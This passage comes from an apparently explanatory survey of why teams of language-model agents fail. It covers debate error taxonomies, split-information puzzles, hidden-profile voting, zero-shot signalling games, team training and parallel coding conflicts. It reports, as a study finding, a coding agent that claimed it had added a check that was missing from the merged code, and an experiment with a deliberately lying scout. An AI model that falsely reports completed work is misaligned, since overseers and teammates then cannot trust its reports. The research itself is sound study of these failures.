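Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy from the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. They fixed six broad categories in advance. Language models then summarised each debate, proposed narrower labels and sorted the evidence under them, while people removed duplicates. To test the taxonomy, they had human annotators describe the errors in 200 failed debates without seeing it, and 93.4 per cent of those errors fitted one of its narrow labels.

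The agents were small or medium-sized open models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-OSS-120B. The study is a year newer than the Berkeley one, but it didn't include the strongest models of 2026.

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer. The last two columns of the table compare these with failed debates from the same six datasets, none of which covers programming.

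| Category | All failed debates | Comparable failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery: the group doesn't correct an error | 3,046 (94.9%) | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus: it agrees or decides badly | 2,677 (83.4%) | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination: roles, moderator or procedure cause trouble | 1,702 (53.0%) | 53% | 14% |
| Tools and evidence: agents miss or misuse information | 1,430 (44.5%) | 38% | 39% |
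| Reasoning: an agent misunderstands or reasons badly | 1,390 (43.3%) | 35% | 35% |
| Communication: agents don't share or challenge ideas well | 456 (14.2%) | 18% | 35% |

These percentages are shares of debates, and one debate can count in several rows. The MAST percentages are shares of all recorded failures, so the two sets aren't comparable. For example, the 83.4 per cent for consensus can't be compared with MAST's 23.5 per cent for verification.

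Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, as were errors with tools and evidence. Nine in ten successful debates contained at least one error. Pitre and colleagues infer that success depends less on avoiding mistakes than on recovering from them. This is plausible, but the 94.9 per cent figure for recovery is weak evidence for it, because a group that talks for several rounds and still gives a wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct an error. The model that labelled the debates also had different instructions for the two sets. For failed debates, the instructions presupposed that something had gone wrong, while for successful ones the model had to find errors without knowing the outcome. This difference probably explains the odd result in the last row, where communication problems seem to go with success, and it could have widened some of the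 other gaps.

Under the narrower labels, agents in 62.1 per cent of the failed debates kept to a wrong interpretation of the question even after a correction or a competing interpretation had appeared. In 59.6 per cent, they agreed too early, without independently checking the answer. In the comparison with successful debates, the first problem occurred in 60 per cent of failures and 8 per cent of successes, and the second in 71 per cent of failures and 20 per cent of successes. Errors peaked in round two, just after the agents first saw each other's answers.

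### How often the moderator is to blame

Pitre and colleagues assigned the label "moderator or hierarchy failure" to 1,379 failed debates, or 42.9 per cent. In the comparison sets, the label applied to 42.5 per cent of failures and 12.0 per cent of successes. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the agent in charge is responsible for many of the failures.

The label, however, covers more than its name suggests. Its largest subdivision, with 856 debates, is unstable coordination, in which the group drifts or keeps changing its mind. A moderator might have prevented that, but in an ordinary debate the moderator does nothing until the end. Weak oversight, such as not asking the right follow-up question, accounts for 348 debates. In 219 debates, the final step selected or put together the wrong answer even though better ones were available. Even if no debate falls into both of these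 last two subdivisions, together they cover fewer than 18 per cent of the failed debates.

Pitre and colleagues compared teams with and without a supervisor that were otherwise identical, using the same questions. The supervised teams changed their answers back and forth less often but failed about as often overall. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect either. Increasing the team from three agents to seven reduced reasoning errors but didn't significantly reduce failures.

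Larger groups were also worse at using a correct answer that only a minority held. In 11.4 per cent of debates with three agents and 17.7 per cent of those with seven, at least one agent outside the majority was right at the start but the group still ended up wrong. The initial majority usually prevailed, whether or not it was right. The final answer was right about nine times in ten when the initial majority was right, and about one time in three when it was wrong. Agents' confidence was no guide to correctness, because it rose more during debates that ended with a wrong answer than during those that ended with a right one.

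Giving the agents access to retrieval produced the biggest improvement. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, it cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Early agreement on a wrong answer also became less common. This suggests that some apparent problems with group behaviour come from a lack of evidence, because agents that can't look anything up have little to rely on besides each other's opinions.

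### Failures that neither list was designed to find

Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their debates don't cover software development, work on shared files or long projects in which agents interact mainly through tools. Nearly all their questions have a fixed right answer, unlike a market survey. The Berkeley traces include software development, but in both studies the agents belong to one system and work on one user's request.

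Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, removed that last condition. They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own closed environment and private documents. The runs used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Some of the failures have no exact counterpart in MAST. In one legal task, the lead agent stated that it hadn't reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it. Another agent on its contact list had the report, but the lead agent never got in touch to ask for it, so the second agent hadn't withheld it in the ordinary sense.

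Poor checking persisted with the newer models. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in the traces fetched a document again or returned to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues don't estimate how common each failure is. They ran each company's models in software suited to those models, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the software.

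## Why do agents that succeed alone fail together?

In early versions of Anthropic's Research feature, the lead agent could give subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Any of the three responses would have been reasonable from an agent working alone. Together, the subagents repeated searches and left gaps, and they couldn't notice either problem because they had no contact with each other.

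### What an assignment has to contain

Anthropic's remedy was to have the lead agent write the fuller instructions described earlier. For the semiconductor request, one assignment might look like this:

| Part of the assignment | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Explain which chips carmakers ran short of in 2021, and why |
| Output format | A table of chip types, causes and dates, with a source for each row |
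| Tools and sources | Web search, with company filings and trade journals ahead of news summaries |
| Boundaries | Stop at the end of 2022, because another subagent covers 2025 |

A lone agent also needs an objective, but it can do without most of the boundaries. Once it has read about 2021, that work is in its history and it can move on. Subagents have separate histories, so the lead agent has to write down in advance which work each one should do.

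Dividing the work is difficult when the task is open-ended. A lead agent may not know that "the semiconductor shortage" could refer to two different events until some agent has searched for it. A quick, broad search before dividing the work helps, and so does a second round of subagents, but both take time.

In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), orchestrators scored lower overall on combining their subagents' results than on dividing the task or briefing the subagents. *SwarmBench* tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, including diagnosing computer failures, searching the web and writing long surveys. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer by itself, so it had to work through subagents. An LLM judge scored all three skills, and the weaker models did especially badly at combining results.

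### What a pair loses when the information is split

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) measured how much performance agents lose when they have to combine their information through conversation. It tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle. In a typical puzzle, two agents each see about half the cells of a maze, and together they see all of it. The agents, which are copies of the same model, exchange messages until one ends the conversation with an answer or they reach 50 exchanges.

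The collaboration tax is the difference between two average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

tax = *s*(one agent with the whole problem) − *s*(two agents with one view each)

The single agent could review its answer once, which partly makes up for the extra passes a pair gets by talking. On average, pairs lost 28 per cent of the single agent's score. A third arrangement, in which one agent received both partial views and had to merge them by itself, helps to locate the loss:

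| Kind of puzzle | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational, such as questions about a family tree | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints, such as scheduling meetings | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent's score fell by 0.03 to 0.05 when it had to merge two partial views. Splitting those views between two agents lowered the score by another 0.10 to 0.27. The models could therefore do the reasoning, and 80 to 86 per cent of the total loss came from having to do it in conversation.

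Stronger models lost less. The weakest lost about half of what they could achieve alone, while GPT-5's average fell only from about 0.99 to 0.93. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one agent. The puzzles, which Sun and colleagues designed to be easy for a single agent, are easy only for the better models. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.58 alone, so some of its pairs' mistakes may come from the puzzles' difficulty.

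Mixed pairs did better than the average of their members would suggest. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35, but GPT-4.1-nano paired with GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76, which is still well below the score for two copies of GPT-5.

### Four steps that failed pairs leave out

Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four steps in a conversation. The first is grounding, which means stating only facts that come from an agent's own view or from something its partner has said. In one street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it listed the eight walls it could see, which put six of them in the wrong place. Its partner, which couldn't see any walls, corrected some other coordinates but never questioned the list, and the two agreed on a route based on the misplaced walls.

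Querying means asking the partner for a specific missing fact. Two GPT-4o-mini agents with six private clues each took turns announcing one clue per message. Neither asked for anything. They ended the conversation after seven messages with 1 of 12 entries right.

Integration means writing out the combined information before proposing an answer. One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent proposed a single step to the right, and its partner agreed and ended the conversation before they had planned a second step.

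In re-derivation, the agent that receives an answer works it out again before accepting it. One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall in one cell, planned a route through that cell and ended the conversation, all in one message, so its partner had no chance to point out the contradiction.

Two-thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of these steps, and 13 per cent had all of them. An LLM judge assigned the labels, and four human experts who relabelled a sample of 100 conversations agreed with each other only moderately on grounding. The labels also can't show whether a missing step caused the failure. To test this, Sun and colleagues prompted the agents to cite a source for every quantity, ask a specific question in their second message, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and recalculate the result before the conversation could end.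 They then removed one instruction at a time.

| Instructions in the prompt | Share of the loss recovered (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% (± 14) |
| Without grounding | 28% (± 15) |
| Without querying | 18% (± 13) |
| Without integration | 36% (± 14) |
| Without re-derivation | 10% (± 13) |

Making an agent re-derive its partner's work seems to be the most valuable of the four instructions, though its importance varied with the kind of puzzle. In the experiment, dropping this instruction removed most of the benefit, while dropping the integration instruction made little difference. In the original conversations, by contrast, missing integration was the best single predictor of a large loss, and re-derivation added almost nothing to the prediction.

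The absolute gain was small, at 0.079 in one of Sun and colleagues' analyses and 0.037 in another, which covers 31 of the puzzles. In the second analysis, the pairs started from an average of 0.40, well below the roughly 0.62 for all 11 models, so the result probably applies more to weak models than strong ones. The agents took fewer turns but wrote 43 per cent more text.

These are artificial puzzles for two agents, chosen partly because agents can describe the same maze or family tree in several ways. Two agents that share a program's source code are less likely to be confused about coordinates, but they can still make the same four mistakes. For instance, one agent might guess from a function's name what it returns instead of asking the agent that wrote it.

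### Facts that only one agent knows

In a hidden-profile task, a group has to choose between options, and the facts that everyone knows point to the wrong one. The facts that point to the right one are scattered, so each member knows some that the others don't. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces the design to Stasser and Titus's work on human groups. In the language-model version in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), nobody tells the agents whether their information differs from that of the others, whereas the agents in the puzzle pairs knew that each had only part of the information.

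Suppose four agents have to hire either Ana or Ben, and every fact in a candidate's favour counts as one point. All four know three facts in favour of Ben and one in favour of Ana. Each agent also knows one fact in Ana's favour that the others don't. For example, one has read her references and another has seen her work sample. Each agent therefore gives Ben three points and Ana two, and a vote before any discussion would be unanimous for Ben. If the agents shared all their facts, Ana would win by five points to three.

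If one agent mentions its private fact, the other three see a tie, but the agent that spoke still prefers Ben. After two have spoken, the two silent agents prefer Ana and the two speakers see a tie. All four prefer Ana only after three have shared their facts. No agent has reasoned badly or deliberately withheld information. They all preferred Ben at the start, and such agreement usually suggests that there is little left to discuss.

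Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports such an experiment with several Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each model went through 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

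Most of these groups were right less than half the time, so they would have done better by guessing at random. This is what we would expect if agents mostly voted according to the shared facts. Anthropic notes the same pattern in research on people, who tend to discuss what everyone already knows. They may never mention a private fact, or may drop it once the group seems to agree.

The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show why it is so large. More capable models generally did better, but even Mythos 5 scored about 15 points below a single informed agent. This is a reason to give all the material to one agent when the work fits into one context window.

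### A source that lies

The same Anthropic publication describes an experiment in which agents were too willing to believe what they were told. An obvious response to the hidden-profile results, making agents more willing to believe a single teammate, could therefore make this problem worse.

A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted programs called scouts, each of which reported on part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

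Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules: one averaged all the scouts' reports, and the other ignored a scout once its reports had contradicted those of two others. On the routing task, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent as the liar lied more often, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models generally came closer to the results of a listener given the liar's identity.

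The two experiments conflict for an agent with only one general level of trust, because one requires more trust and the other less. Let *w* be the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to a claim it can't check itself. In the hiring example, after everyone has spoken, each agent counts three points for Ben and 2 + 3*w* for Ana, because three of Ana's points come from teammates. It chooses Ana only if *w* is above 1/3. Now suppose a listener's reliable evidence favours the north road by one point, and the lying scout falsely reports a closed bridge there, which would count four points against that road if fully trusted. The listener makes the right choice only if 4*w* is below 1, so *w* has to be below 1/4, which is too low to choose Ana in the hiring example.

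With other numbers, one trust level might suit both tasks, but a developer would have to know those numbers in advance. It is safer to make trust depend on the circumstances. Ana's references come from one agent and nobody contradicts them, whereas two other scouts may have reported that the bridge is open. An agent that accepts unconfirmed claims but discounts those that other sources contradict would do well in both cases. It would still have no protection against a lying agent that is the only source for something important.

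Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests a model can learn to tell such cases apart. Anthropic points out that human societies don't leave the problem to individual judgement. People who mislead others damage their reputations, and courts discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness. A subagent that exists for ten minutes has no reputation to lose, so developers who want a similar safeguard have to build it into the system, for example by recording which sources have turned out to be wrong.

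### Cooperating with a stranger

The agents discussed so far had a common language for their reports. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without agreeing on any conventions beforehand. People do this when they step aside for each other in a corridor, and they sometimes fail by stepping to the same side. AI agents face this problem when they come from different developers, as when two companies' self-driving cars meet at the entrance to a narrow tunnel.

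*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with deliberately simple games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

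If the two have agreed that "on" means cat, the light earns them 10 points. Without an agreement, "on" could just as easily mean dog. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will read her signal correctly with probability *p*. If he guesses, the signal earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 points for certain, so the light is better only if *p* is above 0.75. Two strangers have no grounds for such confidence, so Alice should remove the wall.

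Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning of the light was more natural, but then decided that "on" usually means cat and used the light. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Each model had treated its own preference as a shared convention.

More capable models weren't reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess as Bob, which is the best policy for strangers. The much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

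Agents also often fail when paired with copies of themselves. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5 per cent of games, down from 75 per cent. It seemed to act as if a copy would find the same choices natural, but its own choices weren't consistent enough for that to work. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each failed often in seven of the nine games when playing with themselves.

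Hayler and colleagues added a general principle to the prompt, telling agents to avoid any signal they could replace with an equivalent one. The failure rate fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games that required players to develop a convention during play, the principle made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

A principle of this kind is itself a small agreement made in advance, and it works only if independent developers adopt it. The problem is easier inside one company's team, because the developer can write down what each signal means before the agents start.

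### Do agents keep track of what their partners know?

Several of these failures seem to come from weak theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or intends. Alice needs it to predict how Bob will read the light, and an agent in a hidden-profile group needs it to realise that the others haven't seen Ana's references. Hayler and colleagues list weak theory of mind among the likely causes of the failures in their games, but they can't distinguish it from agents failing to notice that no convention exists.

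*ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) summarises earlier tests suggesting that models understand a shared situation much better than they understand a partner. Models scored above 80 per cent on questions about the situation and below 40 per cent on questions about what their partner knew. Some could state a partner's belief correctly but still failed every time on hard tasks that required acting on it.

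Ishfaq and Melo then examined 242 traces from the Berkeley collection that carried one of MAST's labels for misalignment between agents, to see how many failures came from ignoring what a teammate knew or needed. They counted a trace if the teammate's knowledge or needs were clear from it, another agent ignored them, and a better action was identifiable. In one, a supervisor gave account passwords to an agent that needed an access token. Thirty-nine traces, or 16 per cent, met these conditions. Another 146 didn't, 36 had no real partner whose knowledge mattered, and 21 were ambiguous.

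The 16 per cent figure is rough, because 217 of the traces came from a single framework, MetaGPT. It also leaves out failures that involved theory of mind but where the evidence was unclear. Even so, it is a reason not to blame every misunderstanding in a team on poor social reasoning, since many are ordinary problems with tools or procedures.

### Training agents to work as a team

Companies train most language models to follow a user's instructions and complete tasks alone, which may explain why the models cooperate badly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that hand-written roles and rules for teams would be temporary. Users of older models added "let's think step by step" to their prompts until training made it unnecessary. Rules about how many subagents to start could also become unnecessary, because an agent that has seen the task is better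 placed to decide than a developer who hasn't.

The usual method for such training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. About six months after Epoch AI's article, Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, presented a model trained to direct subagents. The announcement on Kimi's website describes an orchestrator that learned to run up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 steps without predefined roles. The subagents stayed frozen, meaning that training changed only the orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the score as

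*r* = *r*(performance) + λ₁ *r*(parallel) + λ₂ *r*(finish)

The second and third terms reward the orchestrator for running subagents in parallel and for getting work finished. Kimi's developers gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ during training, presumably to keep the orchestrator from earning reward for subagents it doesn't need. The full details aren't public, so other researchers can't easily repeat the training.

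An outside test shows the model learned part of the skill. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other orchestrator, but it didn't save the most time. Its average score was 32.8, against 50.5 for GPT-5.4. It came second on two tasks that depend on delegation (diagnosing failures and a treasure hunt) but near the bottom on one that requires combining many search results. The test used its own software and subagents, which may have put Kimi at a disadvantage because it was trained in a different system.

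*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents directly to share information. The agents choose the best of four options from a table of ratings, and each agent sees only some of the ratings. A program calculates the probability *P* that each agent should assign to the correct option, given what that agent knows so far. It then converts *P* into surprisal, −log₂ *P*, which is measured in bits and falls as *P* rises. A message earns points for reducing the other agents' total surprisal.

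For example, if a rating leads two teammates to raise their probability for the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2, each one's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits in total. Repeating something everyone knows is worth nothing, and inventing a rating incurs a penalty. Agents also earn points for asking useful questions and for using what they have heard. In the hiring example, this reward would favour mentioning Ana's references over praising Ben again.

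Chen and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on seven unfamiliar tasks. The table compares four of the results for Qwen3-8B with those for a version rewarded only for the team's final answer.

| Test | Before training | Reward for final answer only | Reward for useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench (hidden profiles) | 64.2% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| SILO-BENCH (calculations on divided data) | 63.5% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
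| SplitQA (facts from separate documents) | 57.5% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Collaboration Tax puzzles | 35.5% | 35.0% | 38.8% |

Training produced the clearest gain on the hidden-profile test, but that test is also the most like the training. Some of the training tables contained shared ratings that favoured a wrong option, as a hidden profile does. The gain on the Collaboration Tax puzzles is smaller than the variation between runs. Across the three models, the share of conversations in which agents ignored each other fell from 26.3 to 22.8 per cent after training. Agents still withheld information in about 19 per cent of conversations and repeated steps as often as before.

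Rewarding the whole team can also work with enough training. In *s³* (November 2026), groups of agents trained with a shared reward did better than independent agents given the same amount of training and number of tokens. The groups had no assigned roles, and they kept their advantage when they were larger than in training. Individual rewards undermined cooperation because agents gained nothing by helping each other. Such experiments are also becoming cheap. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, a tutorial by kashif, mhassanch and colleagues (2026), trains small models to communicate in about five hours for roughly $50.

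Ishfaq and Melo also trained a model on their 39 cases, but the training changed the model too little to alter its answers, so the result is no evidence for or against using the cases as training material.

Open-ended tasks are harder to train for. Chen and colleagues can calculate the value of every message because their program knows the whole table and the correct option, but they acknowledge that this calculation isn't available when the full facts are unknown. In a market survey, for example, nobody can say how many bits a message is worth if it reveals that a small competitor exists.

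## What happens when agents change the same work at the same time?

Agents that build something together change material that their teammates are still using. Suppose two agents are working on a program that lists customers by name. One has to make the sorting ignore capitalization, and the other has to add an option for reverse order. Both must change the same line of code. If one agent's version replaces the other's, one of the changes is lost, so the program needs a single line that does both.

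### Stale copies and hidden dependencies

Programmers guard against lost edits with version-control software such as Git. Each agent works on its own copy of the project, and Git merges the changes afterwards. If two agents change the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and an agent or a person has to decide what the combined version should be.

When agents work in separate copies, each copy goes out of date as soon as a teammate changes something, and the agent using it keeps writing code for the old version. This causes problems when the agent's code depends on the part that changed. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that renames a field while another writes code using the old name. Git finds no conflict because the agents edited different lines, but the program breaks.

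*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a case that is harder to spot. A program looks up prices in a database. Agent A makes it faster by adding a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first look-up, and changes the existing update function to clear the old copy whenever it changes a price. Meanwhile, agent B, which can't see the cache, adds a second function that updates many prices at once directly in the database.

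| Event | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look-up | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent B's function changes the price | 80 | 100 | |
| Second look-up | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Both agents did their jobs correctly, and Git merged their work without a conflict. The fault occurred because agent A introduced a rule that every price update must also clear the cache, and agent B had no information about it.

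To count such failures, Xia and colleagues included only tests that passed with each change alone but failed with the two combined. They built 36 tasks around 12 functions from Django, a widely used package for making websites. While GPT-5.5 wrote code that called one of these functions, a script altered the function, for example by renaming it. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent first received a short message describing the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs recovered. That message was accurate and complete, but an agent working in parallel could rarely count on getting one like it, because its teammate's change would still be unfinished.

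The script broke each function on purpose, so the 97 per cent failure rate doesn't estimate how often this happens. On 417 pairs of changes that Django developers had made, only one of 834 runs showed interference, but those changes had already been through review, when developers may have removed any clashes. An early version of the grading also produced many false alarms because it tested each change only on its own tests but tested the merged code on both sets. A change that broke the other task's test by itself therefore looked like a coordination failure.

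Researchers still don't know how often agents damage each other's work before anyone reviews it. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) argues that this can't be learned from the usual records, because two agents may pick the same task, or one may repeat a teammate's fix, before either submits anything for review. It proposes storing every claim and assignment in Git alongside the code, so that researchers can study them later.

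### Pairs of programming agents

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents that knew about each other and could send messages at any time. The 652 tasks came from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the two agents worked on separate machines, and each had to add one feature to the same starting version of a program. Software then merged their code and ran the tests for both features. The researchers had written a joint solution for every set of features, so they knew the features were compatible.

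Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Part of this decline may be due to having more features to complete. If each extra agent adds a feature, and the features succeed or fail independently, success would fall from 68.6 per cent with two agents to about 57 with three and 47 with four, a smaller decline than the one observed.

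Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't significantly change how often the combined programs worked, even though some agents spent as much as a fifth of their actions on communication. Pairs that stated a plan in their first message had merge conflicts in 29.4 per cent of cases, compared with 51.5 per cent for the rest, and conversations that named exact files and line numbers also led to fewer conflicts. To explain why success rates didn't improve, Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination, which settles who edits which lines, from semantic coordination, which settles what the code should do. In one failed task, two agents agreed on line ranges but never discussed which values their code should use.

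The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | One agent explained its plan, and the other worked as if the plan didn't exist | 42% |
| Broken commitments | An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| Poor communication | Agents left questions unanswered or didn't share what they knew | 26% |

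One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner couldn't have verified the report because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. A promise is more useful if the partner can verify it, for example when an agent pastes the first line of its new function into the message.

These pairs used models from 2025, but a later test suggests that better models still have the problem. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 155 pairs of requests. In 85 of them, both requests change the same code, as in the sorting example. The researchers call these pairs contradictory, although one solution can satisfy both requests. In the other 70, each agent writes one side of a connection,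 and the two sides have to fit.

| Arrangement | Both requests change the same code | Two sides have to fit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Each agent's code generally passed its own tests, and the failures appeared when the two agents' code was combined. Telling an agent that it had a partner made no significant difference. A message channel recovered a small part of the loss and used more tokens. The agents usually talked about the right things, but they read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

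Some of the gap comes from how Mediratta and colleagues chose the tasks. They discarded any contradictory pair of requests if correct solutions written separately worked when simply combined, so agents could hardly satisfy both requests in the remaining pairs without coordinating. They kept a pair of the other kind only if the two solutions passed the joint test together and neither passed it alone. By contrast, two programmers' requests in a large project may well be unrelated.

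Agents that took turns succeeded about half the time. The second agent started from the first one's finished code, so nothing it read was out of date. But taking turns loses the time that parallel work is meant to save, and in a team of 100, an agent might have to wait for 99 others.

### How much time a larger team can save

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computer processors, gives an upper limit on the time a team can save. Let *p* be the share of the work that agents can do in parallel and *n* the number of agents. The speed-up *S*, or how many times faster the team finishes than one agent, is at most

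*S*(*n*) = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If a job takes one agent ten hours and eight of those hours can be split up, ten agents finish the divisible part in 0.8 hours. The other two hours take as long as before, so the total is 2.8 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6. A thousand agents would still need slightly more than two hours, so with *p* = 0.8 no number of agents can finish more than five times as fast as one.

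The law leaves out the work of coordinating, which grows with the number of agents that might interfere with each other. A team of 10 has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs, and a team of 80 has 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160. Going from 10 agents to 80 raises the limit on the speed-up in this example from 3.6 to 4.8, while the number of pairs grows seventyfold. Even if few of those pairs need to communicate, the team still has to identify which ones do.

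Engineers have studied these problems for decades in distributed systems, in which many computers share one job. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether principles from that field also apply to teams of agents. The first version was posted in March, and the paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. Teams of one to five agents wrote small libraries of 20 functions each, for statistics, sales data or drawing. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

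The researchers controlled *p* by putting some of the functions in a chain, in which each one relied on the one before:

| Kind of work | Functions in a chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's limit for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel (*p* = 0.9) | 2 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Mixed (*p* = 0.5) | 10 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Highly serial (*p* = 0.2) | 16 | 4 | 1.2 |

Teams gained most from extra members on the highly parallel work, as the law predicts, though the results varied with the model. Even there, the speed-up stayed well below the theoretical limit. On the serial work, teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent, for a speed-up of 1.13.

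In those runs, a program had divided the functions among the agents in advance. In a second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks, and the median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished files, or started on a function before the one it relied on existed.

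They also talked more and got less done. In one mixed task, 45 per cent of the replies from Gemini 3 Flash agents achieved nothing. In one such reply, an agent said it would stand by and cheer its teammates on. In another run, a Claude agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row, saying it was blocked.

One advantage of letting agents choose tasks freely was that they could take over unfinished work from a slow agent. As a result, the gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds per round, compared with 2.64 seconds in teams with fixed assignments.

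The comparison is less favourable to an orchestrator than it first appears, because the researchers had listed every dependency in advance for the program that assigned the work. An orchestrator with an open-ended task has to discover the dependencies as it goes, and may get them wrong. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* also treats coordination as a scheduling problem, in which a planner gives agents separate parts of the code and merges their work in order of dependency. That works only as far as someone can tell which parts depend on which.

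### Eighty agents build a game

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 Claude agents 12 hours to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Nobody had written down the project's dependencies. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

It also tried three kinds of prompt. The basic one told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

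Anthropic measured coordination in two ways. A pull request is a proposal to add a finished change to the main version of a program, and the change becomes part of the program only when somebody merges it. The first measure was the share of pull requests that agents had merged by the end. The second, code sharing, shows how far agents worked on the same files. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score averages this over its files, giving more weight to those it wrote more of. For example, an agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores

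(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

An agent that wrote half of each file would score 0.5. An agent that never touches a file others work on scores 0.

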